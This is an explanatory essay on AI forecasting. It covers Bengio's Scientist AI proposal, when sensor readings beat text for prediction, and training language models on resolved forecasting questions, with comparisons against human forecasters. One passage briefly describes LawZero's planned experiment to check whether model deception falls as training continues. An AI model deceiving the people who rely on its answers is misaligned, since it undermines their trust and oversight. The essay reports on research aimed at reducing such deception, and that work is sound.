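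Another audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, and Bengio named this kind of drift in meaning. Bengio and colleagues argue that a wrong meaning would eventually conflict with other evidence, such as measurements, translations and contradictory claims. They suggest testing whether the predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X" on topics where it has seen only claims.

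Such tests can catch inconsistency, but a consistent predictor could still report informed opinion instead of fact. The impossibility theorem described earlier covers cases like this. Bengio and colleagues concede that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The predictor might contain information that it can't express as a statement, and users could not ask about that information.

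### Errors that nearly everyone shares

Wiblin also questioned whether ordinary language models need this help, since they rarely endorse conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed about conspiracy theories but said the models still have biases that most people share. He thinks Scientist AI should be less prone to these biases because its explanation of why people say something has to fit everything else in the data.

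How much this helps depends on what else is in the data. The earlier claim had a prior probability of 0.1. If there is a 5% chance that everyone would believe it even if it were false, unanimous agreement among any number of sources favours it by at most $1/0.05 = 20$ to 1, and its probability can't exceed 0.69. The contrary instrument reading would bring it back down to 0.1. The reading could therefore still correct a model that allowed for shared mistakes, but it would barely change the estimate of a model that treated every source as independent and had become almost certain.

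But the model needs a basis for the 5%. It could estimate the figure from past cases in which nearly everyone was wrong, provided the data contain enough of them and include the right answers. Without a measurement or other independent evidence, the estimate for any particular belief would be little more than a guess. Contextualizing the books that talkie learned from would turn their statements about interracial marriage into records of what people wrote before 1931. To conclude that the writers were wrong, the model would also need evidence such as records of how those marriages turned out.

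A preference for short explanations doesn't guarantee the truth either. In Krestnikov's experiments, small language models did not favour correct solutions over wrong ones that followed a consistent rule. Similarly, a widely shared false theory can explain thousands of statements at once. Krestnikov's results may not carry over to Scientist AI because it has a different training target, but they are a reason to test the assumption that facts will explain the data best.

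It isn't clear what evidence would settle a moral claim. But people who disagree about morality can still agree that a particular person called something wrong. Bengio and colleagues say their accuracy argument covers only claims with a definite truth value, and that the predictor isn't guaranteed to reach moral truth.

### Can anyone build it?

Calculating the exact posterior is infeasible because the predictor would have to consider an enormous number of possible explanations. Bengio and colleagues accept this. They give accuracy results for what happens as data and computing power grow, and they recommend wide safety margins, or no answer, when the approximation may be poor. But a predictor that often declines to answer is less useful for forecasting, even if it is honest.

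Some critics also doubt that a system can learn causes without acting in the world. If towns with more flood sirens have more flood deaths, a system may not be able to tell from the records alone that dangerous rivers explain both. Bengio and colleagues reply that other software could search for information or run experiments under explicit rules, while the predictor only estimates probabilities. The data can also include experiments people have already done. This answers part of the objection, but most published experiments would enter the data as communication acts, so the predictor would first have to judge whether to believe the reports.

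Bengio expects Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as an ordinary model of the same size, because it would use the same kinds of neural networks and mostly the same raw data. The mathematical guarantees require training from scratch, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a full-scale model would cost billions of dollars. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to the work. In November, Be Giant said researchers were still building the system.

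In the interview, Bengio described two planned comparisons. In one, LawZero would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch on contextualized data, then compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models of the same size trained on the same raw data. In the other, it would further train an existing model with the new method and check whether deception falls as training continues. This second approach is much cheaper but loses the guarantees. LawZero has also found that most open models' benchmark scores drop after a little further training of any kind. Bengio suspects that the models were overfitted to the benchmarks, which would make it hard to tell whether a lower score reflects a real loss of ability.

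## Which prediction tasks gain from measurements and which need text

A model such as Scientist AI would have to weigh people's claims on many subjects because it would have little else to learn from. For other subjects, instruments have already recorded the answer thousands of times. Four questions help developers tell which situation they are in.

1. Does an instrument record the target itself?
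2. Are the readings frequent enough, over a long enough period, to include many examples of the outcome?
3. Do errors in text about the target follow a consistent pattern?
4. Does the outcome depend on what people say and decide?

If the answers to questions 1 and 2 are yes, a developer can train on sensor readings. The answer to question 3 indicates how much the readings would help. Newspapers report football results almost without error, so a sensor in the ball would hardly improve a model's record of who won. They mostly leave out ordinary weather, so a thermometer adds a great deal. The answer to question 4 indicates whether readings will be enough.

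For question 2, the number of outcomes matters more than the number of readings. A satellite can photograph a wheat field every few days, but the field may have one harvest a year, so 20 years of images cover only 20 harvests. Images of neighbouring fields add less than one might expect, because those fields had the same weather.

A consistent error in text affects a model differently depending on whether the text supplies the target or only the inputs. Suppose a newspaper always overstates rainfall by half. A model trained to predict the newspaper's figures learns the overstatement, but a model trained to predict a rain gauge's readings from those figures learns to cut them by a third. The US Department of Agriculture makes a similar correction to farmers' early-season yield estimates, which tend to be too low, by comparing past estimates with final yields.

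| Task | Is the target measured? | Are there many recorded outcomes? | Does text err consistently? | Do words and decisions matter? | Best source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range weather | Yes | Yes, where there are stations | Yes, it omits ordinary days | Hardly | Readings |
| Patient monitoring | Vital signs are, diagnoses are not | Many readings, few emergencies | Yes, where clinicians share an error | Partly, through treatment | Readings, with notes for context |
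| Epidemics | Partly, through virus in sewage | Few waves of each disease | Yes, it follows public attention | Yes, through behaviour and policy | Both |
| Electricity demand | Yes | Yes | Little text exists | On unusual days | Readings, with text for unusual days |
| Crop yields | Partly, by harvesters and field samples | One or a few harvests a year | Yes, in early estimates | Partly, through planting and policy | Readings and farm surveys |
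| Elections | No, people cast and count votes | No | Yes, polls can miss the same voters | Almost entirely | Polls and text |
| Wars | Troop movements are, intentions are not | No | Yes, through gaps and propaganda | Almost entirely | Text, with satellite images |

The evidence for training on sensor readings is strongest in weather forecasting, because GraphDOP and ObsCast matched or beat physics models on several metrics. The evidence in the other rows is less clear.

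### Electricity demand and other numerical series

Electricity demand suits training on numbers almost as well as weather does. Meters record it continuously, and its main causes, such as the temperature and the time of day, are also available as numbers.

Researchers have disagreed about whether language models help with such series. In 2023, Nate Gruver and colleagues found that GPT-3 and Llama 2 could continue a series of numbers about as well as purpose-built models. In 2024, Mingtian Tan and colleagues removed the language models from three forecasting systems built around them, and in most tests accuracy stayed the same or improved.

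Developers have since trained large models on mixed collections of number series instead of text. *Pythia* (2026) lists a dozen such models. One of them, Chronos, converts values into tokens and predicts them the way a language model predicts words, so the main difference between the two kinds can be their training data.

Numerical models and language models are difficult to compare fairly. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) tests six numerical models that can also use related series, such as a temperature forecast, alongside language models including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The numerical models output nine quantiles, the values that the outcome should fall below 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the time. Language models that had to produce this many numbers ran out of space and made formatting errors, so the researchers asked them only for the median, the 50% value.

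This puts the language models at a disadvantage. The loss for a forecast $f$ of quantile $q$, when the outcome is $y$, is

$$\ell_q = \max\big(q\,(y-f),\ (1-q)(f-y)\big).$$

Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and both kinds of model have learned it perfectly. The average loss is $0.40\sigma$ at the median but only $0.31\sigma$ across all nine quantiles, because the outer quantiles have smaller losses. The language model would score about 29% worse even though its forecast is equally good.

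Language models have an advantage when some of the relevant information is in words. *Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 71 tasks that each pair a series of numbers with a written note. One note says that a heatwave will multiply electricity use for a few hours. The best language models, given the notes, beat numerical models that couldn't use them, but sometimes made very large errors. The notes were true, and some nearly gave the answer. News about a real heatwave is less reliable and seldom says how much electricity people will use.

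The covid-19 lockdowns of 2020 show both the value of text and its limits. Electricity demand fell by around a fifth in several countries, and a model trained only on meter readings would have had no warning. Government announcements gave the date, but there was no earlier lockdown to indicate how large the fall would be. The International Energy Agency observed that demand resembled a prolonged Sunday. A model that could use the announced closure of offices and shops to select past Sundays as the relevant readings might have made a reasonable estimate.

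### Why SensorLM's developers added text

Smartwatches don't record everything a user might want to know. *SensorLM* (Zhang, Ayush and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model trained on 59.7 million hours of data from 103,643 people who wore Fitbit or Pixel watches. In a blog post with the same title, Yang and Ayush (2025) explain that the developers added text because a heart rate of 150 may come from running uphill or from speaking in public, and the reading doesn't show which.

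The watch data had 26 values a minute, including measures of heart rate, movement and skin temperature. One day contains 37,440 values, and writing them out for a language model would take more than 200,000 tokens. SensorLM instead uses a separate network to turn a day's readings into a compact description. The model learns to match each day with the right caption and to write captions.

Few people write descriptions of their sensor data, so a program generated the captions. Statistical captions give averages and extremes, and structural captions describe rises and falls. Semantic captions name activities and periods of sleep, and include moods that wearers logged. Zhang and colleagues trained versions of the model on different combinations of these captions and tested whether they could recognise 20 activities without further training. Each version's score is the chance that it ranks a true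 example of an activity above a false one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Captions used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical only | 51% |
| Structural only | 50% |
| Semantic only | 71% |
| Structural and semantic | 84% |
| All three | 66% |

Statistical and structural captions only restate the readings, so a model trained on them cannot connect a pattern of movement with the word "swimming". The readings still contain much of the information. When the researchers fitted a simple classifier with labeled activities, the statistical-only version reached 76% and the semantic-only version reached 95%. Text mainly supplied the names of the activities, but also helped the network learn which differences between readings mattered.

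Two general language models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 50% and 51% when given the readings as tables. Both are well behind current models, and neither was trained on captions that paired such readings with activities. Averaged over the 20 activities, SensorLM identified only 31% of examples correctly, compared with 5% for guessing.

The captions reintroduce some human error. If wearers log their mood mostly when they are upset, SensorLM may learn that people who log moods are usually unhappy. The health tests have a similar weakness, because their labels for anxiety and high blood pressure came from participants' own reports.

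The data also cover only two months, with an average of 24 days per person. That is enough to learn what a run looks like, but not how someone's readings change over the years before they develop heart disease. Adding more people doesn't lengthen each person's record. For some versions of the model, the gains from adding data also shrank beyond 12 million hours.

### Web searches and sewage as signals of disease

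No instrument counts infections across a whole population, so forecasters use indirect signals. Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, used Google searches to estimate flu levels. Its developers compared 50 million search terms with official figures for the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, and kept the terms that matched best.

David Lazer and colleagues reviewed the results in *Science* in 2014. The estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and at one point in the 2012–13 season they were more than double the official figure. With so many search terms and only 1,152 official data points, some terms matched by chance or because they also peaked in winter. The developers had already removed some of these, including searches about high school basketball. Google had also changed its search engine in ways that may have led more people to search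 for flu.

News coverage could produce a similar error. Suppose 2% of people have flu and 20% of them search for it, while 0.5% of healthy people do. Together they make up 0.89% of the population. If alarming news doubles the rate among healthy people, the total rises to 1.38%. A model trained on ordinary weeks would then estimate that

$$\frac{0.0138 - 0.005}{0.20 - 0.005} = 4.5\%$$

of people had flu, although the true figure was still 2%. Millions of searches make the total very precise but don't reduce this error, because the same news reaches everyone.

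Lazer and colleagues found that simple projections from official reports a few weeks old predicted flu better than Google's search-based estimates. Combining the two worked better still. The searches therefore contained useful information, but the model needed regular correction from a source that didn't depend on searches.

Wastewater monitoring doesn't depend on public attention. Infected people shed genetic material from the virus whether or not they search online, see a doctor or take a test. In 2020 Jordan Peccia and colleagues measured the coronavirus in sewage sludge in New Haven, Connecticut. The sewage signal was zero to two days ahead of positive tests by the date people took them, and six to eight days ahead by the date officials reported them. Most of its lead over reported results therefore came from avoiding reporting delays. The signal was also one to four days ahead of hospital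 admissions.

Sewage has its own systematic errors. If $N$ infected people each shed an amount $s$ per day into a daily flow $Q$, the concentration is

$$C = \frac{N s}{Q}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = \frac{C\,Q}{s}.$$

Rain increases the flow $Q$ and dilutes the sample, but treatment plants measure $Q$ and can correct for it. They don't measure $s$, so if people infected with a new variant shed half as much, every plant's estimate of infections will be half what it should be, and averaging across plants won't help. The samples also leave out the roughly one-fifth of US homes that aren't connected to a sewer.

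The number of infections next month depends partly on whether schools close, whether people get vaccinated and how much they avoid each other, so even a perfect count of current infections would not be enough to forecast it. Text can provide early evidence of these decisions, before their effects appear in sewage measurements.

### Why political forecasts need text

Instruments may record preparations for a war but not the decision to start it. In spring 2021 Russia gathered troops near Ukraine and then withdrew some of them. Satellites photographed another build-up that autumn, and Russia invaded in February 2022. A model trained on images of the spring build-up would have had little basis for predicting an invasion. Government statements provided further evidence, but Russian officials denied planning to invade, so a forecaster had to treat their denials as claims rather than facts.

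Polls also have consistent errors. Before the 2020 US presidential election, national polls overstated Joe Biden's lead by about four points on average, according to a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research. Averaging many polls didn't remove the error, because most of them erred in the same direction. No instrument could have replaced the polls, because the votes it would have measured had not yet been cast.

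Many political events also consist of words, so the text is the event itself as well as a report about it. A tariff takes effect through an official order, and a treaty is a document that governments sign. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) includes a forecasting question about whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a formal ceasefire by a given date. An informal pause in the fighting doesn't count. A satellite might detect such a pause, but it would not detect the signing of an agreement.

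Political and economic events are often too rare or too varied to predict by extending a series of past values. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026), by the forecasting start-up Mantic, argues for language models on this basis. Mantic's system searches for relevant reports, and a language model then estimates a probability from them.

### Training on what happened

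A language model trained only to predict text learns what people write about the future, which may differ from what happens. Developers can train it further on *resolved questions*, which are forecasting questions whose answers are now available. A program gives the model a question and news from before a cutoff date. The model writes its reasoning and a probability $p$, and the program scores $p$ against the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

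One common scoring rule is the *Brier score*, $(p-y)^2$, where lower is better. This is squared error again, applied to outcomes instead of thermometer readings, so the model gets its best average score by giving the event's true probability.

Training on outcomes can correct a consistent error in the news. In late 2025, for example, several articles quoted American officials saying that peace talks over Ukraine were making progress. Suppose officials say that a deal is close in 100 different negotiations, and 15 of them produce a deal by the deadline. A model trained only on news text could learn that optimistic articles tend to follow one another, while one trained on the outcomes would learn to give such deals a probability of about 15%, even when many articles repeat the officials' optimism.

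Turtel and colleagues trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events. The model made eight attempts at each question, and training made the better-scoring attempts more likely. On 965 other questions, training with the Brier score, where lower is better, reduced the average score from 0.186 to 0.165. Always answering 28.5%, the share of those events that happened, would have scored 0.204, so training more than doubled the model's advantage over that constant forecast. The typical gap between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies also fell, from 11 to 6 percentage points.

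The researchers repeated the training with four other scoring rules that all reward honest probabilities. They used a statistical model to estimate how much of each version's improvement came from less systematic bias, less random noise and better use of information. The Brier-trained version gained most from better use of information, while the version trained with a logarithmic score had the least noise. A user who can average many forecasts can tolerate noise but not bias. Most of these comparisons rest on one training run per rule, but the contrast between the Brier and logarithmic versions held up in three runs.

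Other experiments suggest that training on outcomes can correct errors that averaging leaves in place. *Future-as-Label* (2026) found that taking the median of a model's repeated answers helped only modestly, and that training on outcomes helped more. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained a model on live questions as their answers arrived, and the model's accuracy generally improved over eight days. An earlier overview, *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), put the improvement in Brier scores from training on outcomes at 5–10%.

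Mantic trained the same OpenAI model on about 10,000 questions. On a scale where answering 50% every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model rose from 38.6 to 45.8 with Mantic's research and forecasting tools, slightly above the best general models in the test. A version without those tools gained only about 3 points and stayed below 38.6, the first version's starting score. Current information and suitable tools therefore mattered more than training on outcomes.

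Mantic also averaged the predictions of several models. Combining GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro helped little because their predictions were similar. Combining either one with the newly trained model, whose errors were less like theirs, helped more.

### How language models compare with human forecasters

Language models now forecast events about as well as skilled people do. AI systems took the top two places in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026), ahead of more than 600 human forecasters (Thinking Machines, *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)*, 2026). One of the two systems was Mantic's. No AI had won the contest before (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026).

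The same platform runs a separate contest between a team of people and a team of AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 94% of the time. According to Metaculus, the professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026, when the contest had 297 scored questions. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

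A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the ten best, finishing 12 points behind the professionals. Adding forecasters helps only if they are reasonably accurate and their errors differ. Many of the extra bots were probably weaker, and bots built on the same few language models may make the same mistakes.

People who run forecasting contests disagree about how far these results generalise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast* (2026). It argues that short-term questions limit the conclusions, and that an AI that relies on market prices will overreact whenever the market does. It also cites the large lead that Metaculus's professional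 forecasters held over AI, but that lead had almost disappeared by spring 2026.

Even if a model clearly outperformed human forecasters, it could still share some of their errors, because both rely on much the same news. If that news consistently leaves something out, both may make the same mistake, and their ranking won't reveal it.

### Limits of outcome training

Useful questions are scarce. Mantic counted about 848,000 numerical questions that three forecasting platforms resolved in 2026. Removing duplicates left about 304,000, and removing questions about sports, weather and cryptocurrency prices left 6,600. After Mantic dropped trivial questions, such as how many views a video would get, 3,900 remained.

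Developers therefore generate questions from news articles. Mantic made 45,000 this way, and training on them also improved forecasts on public questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a set of about 50,000 generated questions, but *Curating the Future* (2026), which uses the same dataset, reports that training on unfiltered questions made forecasts worse.

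Generated questions are also not independent. A hundred questions about one peace negotiation may all depend on a single decision, much as a hundred readings from one ship's thermometer all depend on the same instrument.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. If an event has a true probability of 10%, a forecast of 5% gets a better Brier score than a forecast of 10% whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 90% of the time. Its average score is still worse, at 0.0925 compared with 0.0900. The difference between the two scores varies so much from question to question that the average difference would need nearly 600 independent questions to reach twice its standard error. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* warns that prolonged training on outcomes can push a model towards probabilities near 0% and 100%.

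Mantic reduces this noise by mixing the outcome score with a score based on a reference forecast from several leading AI models. As with weather models trained on both reanalysis and readings, the best forecast is a weighted average of the two targets. If the true probability is 10%, the reference is 30% and the weights are equal, the best forecast is 20%. The reference makes training steadier, but any error the leading models share becomes part of the target.

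Answers also arrive slowly. The questions in Turtel and colleagues' experiment covered events only 7 to 90 days ahead. A developer who wants to train on ten-year forecasts must either wait ten years or use old questions. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) takes the second approach by replaying past events with the outcomes hidden.

A model answering an old question may have learned the answer in its original training, or a search may return an article from after the event. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu et al. (2026) recommend testing models on questions that were still open during training. Mantic's search tools return only material from before the date of each forecast, including past versions of Wikipedia pages.

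A model can have an unfair advantage in tests on past questions even if it hasn't learned the answers. FutureSearch found no sign that Claude Opus 5 had learned the outcomes of its test questions, but the model's training data were more recent than those of some competitors, which may have helped it choose better searches.

Some predictions can never be checked because the situation they describe doesn't happen. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, among the problems that AI forecasters still face. Mantic has made 100,000 forecasts of companies' 2027 revenue and earnings under 50 scenarios, both as if each scenario happens and as if it doesn't. Only one forecast in each pair can be compared with an actual result. Similarly, hospital records show what happened to treated patients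 but not what would have happened to them without treatment.

Finally, someone has to decide what happened, usually from reports. Turtel and colleagues took their outcomes from news articles published after the forecast. If journalists miss some of the attacks in a district, a model trained on their articles will learn to forecast too few attacks, and testing it on more news-based questions wouldn't expose the error. A model trained on a news-based conflict dataset would have the same problem.

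One of Mantic's generated questions is how many vessels Japan's Foreign Ministry will have most recently reported as remaining in the Persian Gulf. The correct answer is whatever the ministry reported, so a model can answer correctly even if the ministry has miscounted. A developer who wanted the actual number of ships could check the ministry's figure against satellite images, but would have no such images to check for a question about whether a government intends to keep a treaty.
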